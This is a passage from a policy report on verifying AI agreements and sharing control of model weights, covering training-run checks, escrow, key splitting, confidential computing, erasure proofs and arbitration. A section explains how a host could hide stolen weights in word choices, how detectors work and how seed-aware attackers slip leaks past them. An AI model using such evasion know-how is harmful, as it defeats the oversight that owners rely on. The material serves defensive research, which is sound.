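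Another approach lets the operator's chips round as they normally do and has the verifier imitate them. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a way to reproduce an AI chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing the chip's software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, did something similar for language models' answers, using software that imitates several types of NVIDIA chip. The operator loses no speed, but has to record enough about how it ran the model for the verifier to reproduce the results. Rounding errors then help the verifier identify which hardware and software produced an answer. Requiring an exact match also prevents the operator from hiding data or extra work in small differences between the results.

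### Checking a claimed training run

A verifier may ask an operator that has finished training to show how it made the model. In the simplest test, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals during training, and the verifier repeats a few of the stretches between them. Researchers introduced this idea in 2021 as proof of learning, and others soon found ways to cheat. For example, an operator could join parts of two different runs and present them as one. Only the join would look wrong, and a verifier checking a few random stretches would probably miss it.

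Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed stronger tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call the general idea proof of training data. The operator must start from random weights, use the data in a random order, and be able to show that it chose neither the weights nor the order. This makes it much harder to work backwards from a finished model and invent data that would have produced it.

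The verifier also checks the saved weights for signs of recent training data. A model usually does slightly better than expected on examples it has just been trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. If the operator says it used certain documents just before saving the weights, the model should show the effect on those documents. If it does not, the operator probably used something else. The verifier can check every stretch of training this way without repeating it, so it can also find where different runs were joined.

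These tests have caught the cheating methods that researchers had thought of, but they do not rule out others. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could submit a training program that secretly copies in finished weights hidden in the data. They also note that the rule about random order does not suit forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces new training data as it learns, because that data does not exist in advance and so cannot be shuffled.

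Small changes are the hardest to catch. If an operator falsified 1 per cent of the steps in a run, a verifier that repeated 300 random steps would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the operator falsified one step in a million, a verifier that repeated 10,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance. Small changes matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model with only a few pieces of data.

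Their answer is to have many people share the work, each repeating different steps until together they have covered the whole run. The results have to match exactly, so the checks would reveal a change to even one training example. They published the model's training data, its code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step so that anyone can take part. A government would not publish all this for its best model, but the same checks could take place on computers that it and its rival guard together.

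Even a complete check of this kind shows only that the declared data and code produced the declared weights. If the operator put the harmful examples in the declared data, the results would match, and someone would still have to find those examples by studying the data. The operator could also have trained a second model without declaring it.

### Who checks the instruments?

Each side has reason to distrust equipment the other made. A verifier may fear that a chip gives false reports, and an operator may fear that a sensor is spying. A manufacturer's assurance may not remove that distrust, as NVIDIA found in China.

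The parties could physically inspect the chips. Engineers can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare it with the published design. This destroys the chip, so the parties would inspect only a random sample. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and its maker would have to reveal valuable secrets for the comparison to be useful. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable opponent.

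Simple devices are easier to inspect. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps and sensors should have as few functions as possible and open designs that both sides have studied. The operator could take apart a random sample to look for hidden transmitters, and the verifier could use seals to detect tampering with the rest.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. In their design, a piece of glass splits the light in the fibre that carries hashes to the verifier, so the operator receives an identical copy and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides produce them together. Typically, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result. The design still depends on people making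 sure that the building has no other cable or radio link to the outside.

A similar division of duties could work for the computers that analyse the evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply these computers and protect them from tampering. The operator would guard the room and control what left it, perhaps allowing out only a "yes" or "no". The verifier could then trust the answer, and the operator could let the computers analyse its secrets because it controlled what information got out.

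### When an honest operator looks guilty

Evidence from instruments that both sides trust can still have two explanations. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the declared work accounts for all 100,000 chips in a data centre. The verifier adds up the declared operations and assumes that the chips ran at 50 per cent of their top speed. If they ran at only 40 per cent because the operator's code was inefficient, the declared work will seem to need only 80,000 chips, and the operator will appear to be hiding the work of the other 20,000.

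The verifier can avoid this false alarm by assuming 40 per cent instead. But an operator that secretly reaches 50 per cent could finish its declared work on 80,000 chips and use the other 20,000 for something else. The verifier therefore has to choose between accusing slow operators and missing efficient cheats. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators improve their programs, and comparing the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce.

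Other anomalies have simpler causes. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A chip fault can also occasionally change a number, which would make an honest party in a refereed dispute appear to be lying. Such faults are rare and unlikely to happen twice in the same place, so the parties should repeat the disputed calculation before anyone draws a conclusion.

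For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, like those set up under some arms-control agreements. It could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by repeating more of the declared work or interviewing more staff. If doubts remained, it could ask to see information that is normally secret. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some of its chips during the investigation, or the other parties could impose a partial penalty.

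These steps are useful only if the parties agree on them beforehand. Otherwise an operator can dismiss any question as harassment, and a verifier can use any anomaly as an excuse to see its rival's secrets. A demand to switch chips off is especially easy to abuse, so the agreement could require the verifier to compensate the operator if it finds nothing.

The parties also need to agree on how large a discrepancy they will ignore. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent allowance would leave 5,000 chips unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six days, but would need almost 16 years to perform 10<sup>27</sup>. The allowance would therefore be safe under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations but would make a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> meaningless.

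## Can weights be held so that no party controls them alone?

Inspectors may be able to confirm what a data centre is running, but its operator still has the weights and can keep using them during a dispute. Companies or governments that share a model could instead give the weights to a third party, or lock them so that several holders must act together to unlock them. Both methods work well for a stored file, but control of a running model is much harder to share because the computer that runs it normally needs the weights in readable form.

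### How software escrow works

A business that buys software usually gets a program it can run, but not the source code needed to repair or change it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the business may have no way to do either. With software escrow, the supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer only under agreed conditions. Escode, a company that sells this service, describes three stages in its guide *What is software escrow*. The supplier regularly updates the deposit to match the version in use. The agent checks that the code is complete, contains no malware and builds into a working program. If a release condition occurs, such as the supplier's insolvency, the agent transfers the deposit to the customer.

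The parties choose these conditions when they set up the escrow, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Software Escrow*. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* gives insolvency, discontinued support and material breach as examples. An escrow agent can look up an insolvency in a public register but may be unable to tell whether a breach was material.

Escrow contracts therefore usually include a procedure for disputed releases. In a common version, the customer notifies the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the supplier has about ten working days to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until both sides sign a joint instruction or a court or arbitrator decides. The delay hurts the customer more than the supplier, which still has its own copy. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a New York template, also covers a US bankruptcy rule that can let customers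 keep using licensed technology after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract.

### What a model deposit has to contain

Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* points out that standard escrow agreements don't usually cover model weights, training data or collections of prompts. To run a deposited model without its developer's help, a customer would need at least the following.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
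|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run |
| The code that runs the model, and the exact versions of other software it needs | Nobody knows which calculations to do with the weights |
| The tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Settings, including the number format, chat template and safety filters | The model runs but behaves differently |
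| Test prompts and the expected answers | Nobody can tell whether the deposit works |
| Access to enough chips | The files sit unused |

An escrow agent can store the files cheaply, but few agents own the chips needed to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight each. Renting 16 H100s would cost about $38 an hour at the price quoted earlier, so the agent could afford a test run. Serving millions of users would take thousands of chips, and the customer would have to reserve them in advance.

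In a useful test, the agent would load the deposit onto machines the developer does not control, run the test prompts and record a hash of the files. The agent should also send the same prompts to the developer's live service and compare the answers. Otherwise the developer could deposit an older or weaker model that still passes the test.

A deposit also goes out of date quickly, because freely downloadable models may catch up with it within a year. Codekeeper copies its customers' systems into its vault every day and checks them every month. But a developer that is running out of money or preparing for a dispute may stop sending updates when the customer is most likely to need them. The contract could make a missed update grounds for releasing the deposit.

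Many suppliers cannot deposit the weights because they build their products on a model they rent from someone else. Codekeeper offers users a way to recover their prompts and workflows if the underlying model is withdrawn, and to run them on the same model or another. This saves customers from rebuilding their products but gives them no control over the model.

### Splitting the key

An agent with a complete deposit has a usable copy of the model, which it could leak, lose to hackers or hand to its own government. The parties can avoid relying on one agent by encrypting the weights and dividing the key.

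The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means each result is divided by 11 and only the remainder is kept. Whoever splits the secret picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line 7 + 5x. Each holder receives one point on the line, called a share.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
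|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 22 | 0 |

If Ana and Ben compare shares, they see that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from Ana's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Any other pair can find the same line.

On her own, Ana knows only one point. Her share could come from a secret of 0 and a slope of 1, or from a secret of 3 and a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so she can learn nothing about the secret from her share, however much computing power she has.

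To protect a model, its owner would encrypt the weights with a random 256-bit key and split only the key, using a number much larger than 11. The encrypted file could then be stored anywhere. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders who must cooperate to recover the key.

| Arrangement | Fewest holders who can open the file | Fewest who can block access by refusing | Shares that can be lost safely |
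|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Two companies that share a model might choose the first arrangement, each holding one share and giving the third to a neutral custodian or arbitrator. The companies could open the file together without the custodian. If they disagreed, the custodian could side with either company but could not use the model alone.

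A holder could hand in a false share, which would produce the wrong key. The parties can guard against this by recording a commitment to each share when they divide the key. The person who divides the key is harder to guard against, because that person knows the whole key and presumably has the unencrypted weights too. Several holders can generate a key jointly so that none of them ever sees all of it, but the developer had the weights before they were encrypted, so the others have to trust that it kept no copy.

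### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Split custody protects the weights only while they are stored. To run the model, someone has to combine the shares and decrypt the weights in a computer's memory. Whoever controls that computer can then copy the weights and use them without the shares. The parties could put the computer in a building that they guard together, with two locks and no unexplained cables. Engineers have also developed several ways to keep a machine's operator from reading what is on it.

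Confidential computing is by far the cheapest option. The keyholders could agree on a program that runs the model but cannot export the weights. Before sending their shares of the key, they would check the machine's attestation and refuse if it was running any other program. The shares would travel encrypted to the protected part of the hardware, which would combine them without revealing the key to the operator. Each change to the program would need the keyholders' approval, so a group large enough to withhold the key could also block upgrades.

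In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same eight NVIDIA B200 chips with and without this protection. The protection slowed responses to prompts by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system, but by 30 to 40 per cent on a badly configured one. It slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent, because chips exchange a lot of data during training and the hardware has to encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100.

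Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they did not test whether anyone could break the protection. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could break it. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then make it look as if a model was running under protection when it was not. Rivals should therefore use confidential computing in addition to joint guards, not instead of them.

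Another approach, fully homomorphic encryption, computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to run Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. The model took 94.5 seconds just to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. At the speed assumed in the previous section, one H100 would need about 5 milliseconds without encryption, so the encrypted version takes roughly 18,000 times as long. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system that anyone can use.

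Both systems encrypt the user's prompt, but the server can read the weights. Joint owners would instead need the weights to be encrypted and the keyholders to decrypt the answers together. This is possible in principle but would be even slower, because most steps would multiply two encrypted numbers, which takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

The parties could also calculate directly with shares. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe also hold 5, 8 and 0, their shares of a second secret, 2, on the line 2 + 3x. If each adds their two shares, they get 6, 3 and 0 modulo 11, which lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the secrets. They have added 7 and 2 without anyone seeing either number. Multiplication is harder because the holders have to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each token.

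PUMA, a 2023 system that *Cachemir* (2026) cites in its work on encrypted models, uses this approach. It splits the weights and the prompt among three servers, which need about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. A 300-token answer would take about 25 hours, which is far too slow for ordinary use. This setup comes closest to split custody of a running model, but it protects the weights only if no two servers combine their pieces.

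Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose giving everyone a copy of the model but requiring the owner's permission for each use. The owner would alter the model so that it gives good answers only if the prompt comes with a valid permission code. A user would send the owner a short summary of the prompt, such as a hash, and receive a code that works only for that prompt. Joint owners could divide the key that produces the codes. However, an owner who sees only a hash can count uses and charge for them but cannot judge whether they are harmful.

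The proposal requires that even someone with full access to the altered file cannot rebuild a version that works without codes. This is hard to meet, since researchers have removed trained refusals from open models for less than $200. A check that runs on the user's own computer is safe only if the user cannot remove it, which again requires protected hardware or very slow cryptography.

| Method | Who can read the weights during use | Reported cost | What could defeat it |
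|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | 1–8% slower for answers, 10–13% for training | Physical attacks; a dishonest chip maker |
| Encrypted prompts | The server | 25 seconds on eight H100s to read 128 tokens | Nothing needs defeating, since the weights are exposed |
| Divided data | Nobody | About five minutes per token | Two servers that collude |
| Permission codes | The user, in altered form | Depends on the design | Editing out the check |

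### A model shared between countries

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies shared control to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought wants to prevent any one country from controlling the most powerful AI, because that country might use it to dominate the world. It favours a coalition of democracies, partly because each member would fear losing power to the others and so would insist on checks and balances.

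The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. A small group of founding countries would own the project and ban the training of leading models outside it. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and run the project day to day. As Forethought explains, other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic.

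Intelsat's members shared all its technical information. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AGI project could share less, by distributing encrypted chunks of the weights among the founding members. This is weaker than splitting a key with secret sharing, where a group that is one share short learns nothing. A country that had four of five chunks and could decrypt them would have most of the model, and might be able to fill the gap by retraining. Meta built Llama 3.2 3B partly from layers of a larger model, so an incomplete set of weights can be a useful starting point.

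Key shares also need not match voting shares. Suppose the project divides the key into 100 shares and gives 52 to the United States and 48 to its partners. If 51 shares are enough to recover the key, the United States can use the weights alone. If 60 are required, it needs at least eight shares from its partners, who still cannot recover the key without it.

But a project that trains and uses its models every day has to keep decrypted copies on working machines. If those machines are in the United States and only Americans guard them, the partners' shares protect only a backup, because the Americans already hold usable copies of the model. For the split to matter, the partners would also need staff in the data centre, a say over what software it runs and some way to stop it.

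### Proving that a copy is gone

When a joint project ends, one party may promise to delete its copy. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk no longer contains the weights but cannot rule out copies on other disks, since a drive small enough to carry out in a pocket can hold a terabyte.

Computer scientists have developed proofs of secure erasure, which show that a device has overwritten its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes the earliest, from 2010. A verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then sends a key. The device must use the key to calculate a hash of all the data and return it. Because the device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, it has to store all the data, which overwrites whatever was there before.

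The device could cheat by passing the data to a second machine to calculate the answer. Most of these proofs therefore assume that the device is cut off from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) shows that a proof can still work if outside help is available but slow. The verifier sends a series of quick challenges and times the replies, which would arrive late if the device had to get help from another machine.

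Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven of these methods on three small devices like those in household gadgets. The slower devices took several seconds. The largest had about 440 kilobytes of memory, less than a two-millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The methods also aim only to remove malicious software, so a laboratory might still be able to recover traces of the old data. Even if they worked at the scale of a data centre, they would prove only that the tested machines were clean at the time of the test, so a party that had copied the weights elsewhere beforehand would still pass.

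Deletion is easier if the parties prepare for it. If every copy of the weights has always been encrypted, destroying the key makes them all useless at once, including copies nobody remembers. If any two of three holders can recover the key by combining their shares, two of them can destroy it by destroying theirs. They still have to prove they did so. If the shares have never left special security hardware, the parties can destroy that hardware in front of witnesses. Destroying the key does not help if someone copied the weights while they were decrypted for use.

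### How US regulators check deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, when it required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had wrongly collected, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. The FTC has relied mainly on the companies' own statements that they complied.

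The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which had trained face-recognition models on photos from its storage app, is typical. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement "sworn under penalty of perjury". The FTC could also demand records within ten days and interview staff who agreed to talk. The order did not require anyone to examine the company's computers.

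In a more recent case, the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the face-recognition models it had trained on them. The FTC had settled with OkCupid the month before, without a fine, and had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai had the photos for twelve years, and its certification cannot show whether anyone made other copies in that time.

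A sworn statement still provides some assurance when its author lives in the United States and could go to prison for lying. Former employees can also expose a false statement. A company in a rival country would risk much less by lying. The FTC may now order deletion less often, since Commissioner Mark Meador described it in 2026 as among the "more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. But Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that other regulators and people who sue AI companies have begun asking for deletion, including in cases that don't involve unlawfully collected data.

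### Weights that leave in the answers

A party that hosts a shared model could also steal its weights by hiding them in the answers sent to users. A model can often choose between words that fit equally well, such as "big" and "large". An attacker who controls the server could use "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, encoding the weights in text that would look normal. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect the answers and rebuild the file.

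*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. Models choose tokens partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If a trusted machine reruns the same prompt with the same seed, it should produce almost the same answer. Rounding differences between chips cause a few mismatches, so a thief can hide information only in mismatches that look like these. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. With heavy traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

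The result holds only if the trusted machine is honest, the logs are complete, the attacker doesn't know which answers the verifier will check, and the weights have no other way out. The trusted machine also needs its own copy of the weights, so joint owners would have to guard that machine as carefully as the server.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) note that Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how their earlier method should combine evidence from many answers. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token the method rated as dangerous, they wrongly flagged nearly every honest server and completely missed a simple attack. Their own detector adds up the evidence after each answer and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. It caught every simulated attacker who did not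 know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could hide information only where two tokens were almost tied, which is where honest machines often disagree too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector missed leaks of up to 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers. An attacker who already had the encrypted weights could then decrypt them, so the machine that answers users should never have access to the key for the stored file.

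The owners also have to check the building's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an inspector may easily confirm that a site is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but will find it harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights require.

### When two people claim to be the depositor

A custodian can keep an asset safe and still not know whose orders to follow. The Bank of England has had this problem with Venezuela's gold since 2019. *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026) reports that Venezuela deposited about 31 tonnes there in 2008.

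In early 2019 Britain backed Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's legislature, who had declared himself interim president and accused President Nicolás Maduro of rigging the 2018 election. Each man appointed a board to run the central bank, and the two boards gave conflicting instructions about the country's gold at the Bank of England, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Maduro's board wanted to withdraw the gold, and Guaidó asked the Bank to refuse. The Bank kept the gold, and the dispute went through the English courts.

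| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | High Court | Whom does Britain recognise as president? | Guaidó |
| October 2020 | Court of Appeal | Was that recognition clear? | No |
| December 2021 | Supreme Court | Was that recognition clear? | Yes |
| July 2022 | High Court | Should English courts accept the Venezuelan rulings that favoured Maduro's board? | No |
| June 2023 | Court of Appeal | Was the High Court right about those rulings? | Yes |

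In the first ruling, Judge Nigel Teare held that the courts had to follow the British government's view of who was president, because "there cannot be two presidents of Venezuela", according to DW's *UK judge denies Maduro over $1 billion in gold*. The appeal judges disagreed only about what that view was. *Maduro government wins UK appeal over Venezuelan gold* reports that they thought it ambiguous because Britain still had diplomatic relations with Maduro's government. The judges did not ask who actually governed Venezuela or who would make better use of the gold. The custodian's government therefore had great influence over the outcome, although it was not a party to the deposit.

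Winning in court did not get Guaidó the gold either. Venezuela's opposition ended his interim government in January 2023, and US forces captured Maduro three years later. Maduro's former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and asked for the gold to help pay for recovery from the earthquakes of June 2026. In August her side and members of the legislature elected in 2015 agreed to recover it together, with international auditors checking how they spend it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts*. The gold was still in London on 27 November, when the ruling party announced that a British official would visit Caracas to discuss it, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says UK Envoy to Visit on Gold* (2026).

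The Bank had good reason to wait, since a custodian that pays the wrong claimant may have to pay again. Someone holding model weights has even more reason to wait, because nobody can recall a file once the wrong party has copied it. But waiting reduces the value of a model much more than the value of gold. The disputed gold and related assets were worth $1.95 billion in 2023 (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023, *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*). By November 2026, the 31 tonnes of gold were worth about $3.6 billion. A custodian that had frozen OpenAI's best language model in 2019 would now have GPT-2, which anyone can download and run on a laptop.

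An escrow contract for weights could prepare for such a split. It could name, say, five people who can act for the depositor and require three of them to sign any order, so that a new board could not take control just by claiming authority. During a dispute, the custodian could let existing users keep using the model but refuse to release or retrain it. The contract could also set a deadline for a decision and specify who gets the weights if nobody decides in time.

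The parties should also choose the custodian's country carefully, as the United States and Iran did when they set up an escrow through Algeria in 1981. Placing three key shares with custodians in three countries would stop any one government from deciding alone who the depositor is, because a claimant would have to persuade two custodians. But nobody could open the file if one court ordered release to one side, another ordered release to the other, and the third custodian did nothing.

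## Can arbitrators decide, and whose standard would they apply?

A custodian that receives conflicting orders needs someone to decide which side is entitled to the weights. Parties that do not trust each other's courts can use arbitration, in which they choose private judges and agree to obey the judges' decision. Expert determination is a narrower method in which a specialist gives a binding answer to one question of fact, such as whether a file matches a hash.

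### An authority made by consent

Arbitrators get their power from a contract. The contract usually states which disputes they may decide, how the parties choose them and which law they apply. It also names a seat, the country whose courts supervise the arbitration. An American developer and a Chinese cloud company could choose Singapore, so that neither had to appear in the other's courts. They should agree on this when they sign the deal, because once a dispute has begun, the company holding the weights has little reason to accept an arbitrator who might take them away.

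Consent to arbitration would mean little if the losing party could avoid the award by returning to its own country. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have therefore joined the New York Convention (formally the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*). If one party sues despite a valid arbitration clause, courts in these countries must send the dispute to arbitration when the other party asks. They must also enforce awards made in other member countries. If a tribunal in Singapore orders a cloud company to pay a developer $50 million, the developer can collect in any member country where the company has money or property. No comparable treaty for court judgments has as many members, which is one reason Dutch rulings have had so little effect on Nexperia's Chinese unit.

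The loser can resist only by proving one of five defects:

- the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the loser had no proper notice or no chance to present its case;
- the arbitrators decided something outside their mandate;
- the parties had agreed on a different tribunal or procedure;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside.

A court can also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate public policy. ICCA, an association of arbitration specialists, stresses in its guide for judges that these are the only grounds for refusal. Mistakes about the facts are not among them. If an arbitrator misread a provenance test and wrongly found that a model was stolen, the loser would normally still have to obey the award.

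The Convention does not cover expert determination. English courts will generally hold the parties to an honest expert's answer, even if it is wrong, as long as the expert answered the question in the contract. But the winner has to enforce that answer as a contractual promise, which is harder abroad.

### Where consent runs out

A company that thinks a rival has stolen its weights usually has no contract with that rival, and so no arbitration clause. It may have an arbitration clause with the employee who took the file, but an award against the employee does not bind the rival. The same problem arises whenever a disputed model is sold to someone who never signed the original agreement.

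A state can agree to arbitrate a purchase contract, but it will rarely let arbitrators decide whether a chip export endangers national security. An arbitrator could decide whether a contract required a supplier to deliver chips, but could not grant the export licence. Many countries, including the United States and China, also apply the Convention only to disputes that their own law treats as commercial.

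But American courts do not accept every objection based on foreign policy. In Parsons & Whittemore v RAKTA (1974), an American company had abandoned a paperboard mill it was building in Egypt after the 1967 war, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States. The company argued that enforcing an award against it would violate public policy, but a federal appeals court enforced the award because it thought public policy covered only the most basic notions of morality and justice, not every strain in foreign relations. An AI company could therefore not escape an award just because its government had become hostile to the other side's, though an award that required the company to break an export ban would be much harder to enforce.

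Orders to do something are also harder to enforce than orders to pay. The winner can collect money wherever the loser has assets, but an order to delete weights has to be enforced against the people running the machines. If the courts in the country where the machines are located will not enforce it, the winner can only ask for damages and look for assets elsewhere.

### The JAMS rules for AI disputes

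JAMS (2024), an American company that provides arbitrators and mediators, has rules for AI disputes that took effect on 14 June 2024. They cover any machine-based system that can do tasks that would otherwise require cognition, so they could apply to a chess computer as well as a language model. The rules apply only if the parties agree to them, either in a contract clause or after the dispute begins. Once a case has started, a party can leave only if all the others agree. If a party refuses to take part, the arbitrator can go ahead but must base the decision on evidence, not on the party's absence.

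Under the JAMS rules, a protective order applies automatically unless the parties agree on another. O'Neal and Artigliere explain in *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* that each party may use the other side's information only for the case. Under most other rules, the parties would have to ask for such protection. The JAMS rules also require them to keep the proceedings and the award confidential.

A party that wants to examine the other side's model, training data or hardware has to send experts to a secure environment, and the experts may not take anything out. This arrangement would suit the confidential weight tests described earlier.

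However, the party whose model is being examined sets up this environment and could dishonestly load a different model. The expert could check the file against that party's live service, as with an escrow deposit. Checking it against a hash that the party committed to before the dispute would be better.

The arbitrator names an expert only if both parties ask for one. The parties share the cost equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise. The expert writes a report answering the arbitrator's questions and may testify at the hearing. A suspect who expects a bad result can refuse to join the request, and the arbitrator must then choose between the experts each side has hired. Parties that want a neutral test should therefore agree to it in their contract. JAMS is supposed to offer a list of suitable experts, but had not published one when O'Neal and Artigliere wrote in December 2024.

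The time limits are short. After the first procedural meeting, the parties have at most 75 days to gather evidence about the facts and 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing must begin within 60 days of the end of the 75-day period, which is day 135 at the latest, though the arbitrator can extend the limits for good reason. Goodwin's *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026) compares this with nearly three years for the average federal civil case. Even so, leaving 10,000 H100 chips idle for 135 days would cost about $76 million in lost rent at the price quoted earlier.

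### Emergency orders

Many arbitration centres offer an emergency arbitrator, who can make temporary orders before the parties have chosen the main tribunal. The table compares JAMS with the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, whose current rules took effect in January 2025.

| | JAMS | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Usually within 24 hours of the request | Within 24 hours, once the centre accepts the request |
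| Deadline for a decision | None, but the arbitrator sets a timetable within about two business days | 14 days after appointment |
| Order before the other side hears of the request | No such procedure; the applicant must notify the others or explain its attempts to do so | Possible within 24 hours of appointment, for up to 14 days |

The Singapore procedure for acting without notice matters more for weights than for chips, because a thief who learned of the request could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. But the arbitrator can only order the holder not to copy or move the file, while a court can send officers to seize the disks.

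Courts sometimes enforce these temporary orders. In 2013 Yahoo wanted to pause the transfer of its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system. An emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to continue, and a federal court in New York confirmed the order within weeks. Similar orders could keep a model running for its customers during a dispute.

A case in India ended very differently. In October 2020 an emergency arbitrator at the Singapore centre barred the supermarket chain Future Retail from selling its shops to the Indian company Reliance, a sale that Amazon said its contract ruled out. India's Supreme Court held in August 2021 that the order was enforceable. Meanwhile, Reliance had taken over the leases of many of the shops, and Future had stopped paying the rent. Reliance, which had never signed Amazon's contract, began taking possession of the shops in February 2022 and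 eventually took hundreds. An AI developer could similarly win an order against its cloud provider and then lose the machines to the provider's landlord.

There appears to be no published arbitration award on who controls a set of model weights or a block of computing capacity. Confidential awards may exist, but they do not help others predict how an arbitrator would define a derived model or a justified suspension. Arbitrators may therefore decide many AI disputes without building up a body of public examples, as courts do.

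### Judges who can carry out their own decisions

The procedure for disputes over internet domain names avoids the problem of enforcement. Since 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has required the companies that register names under endings such as .com to put the same dispute policy in every customer's contract. A trademark owner who wants someone else's domain name must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

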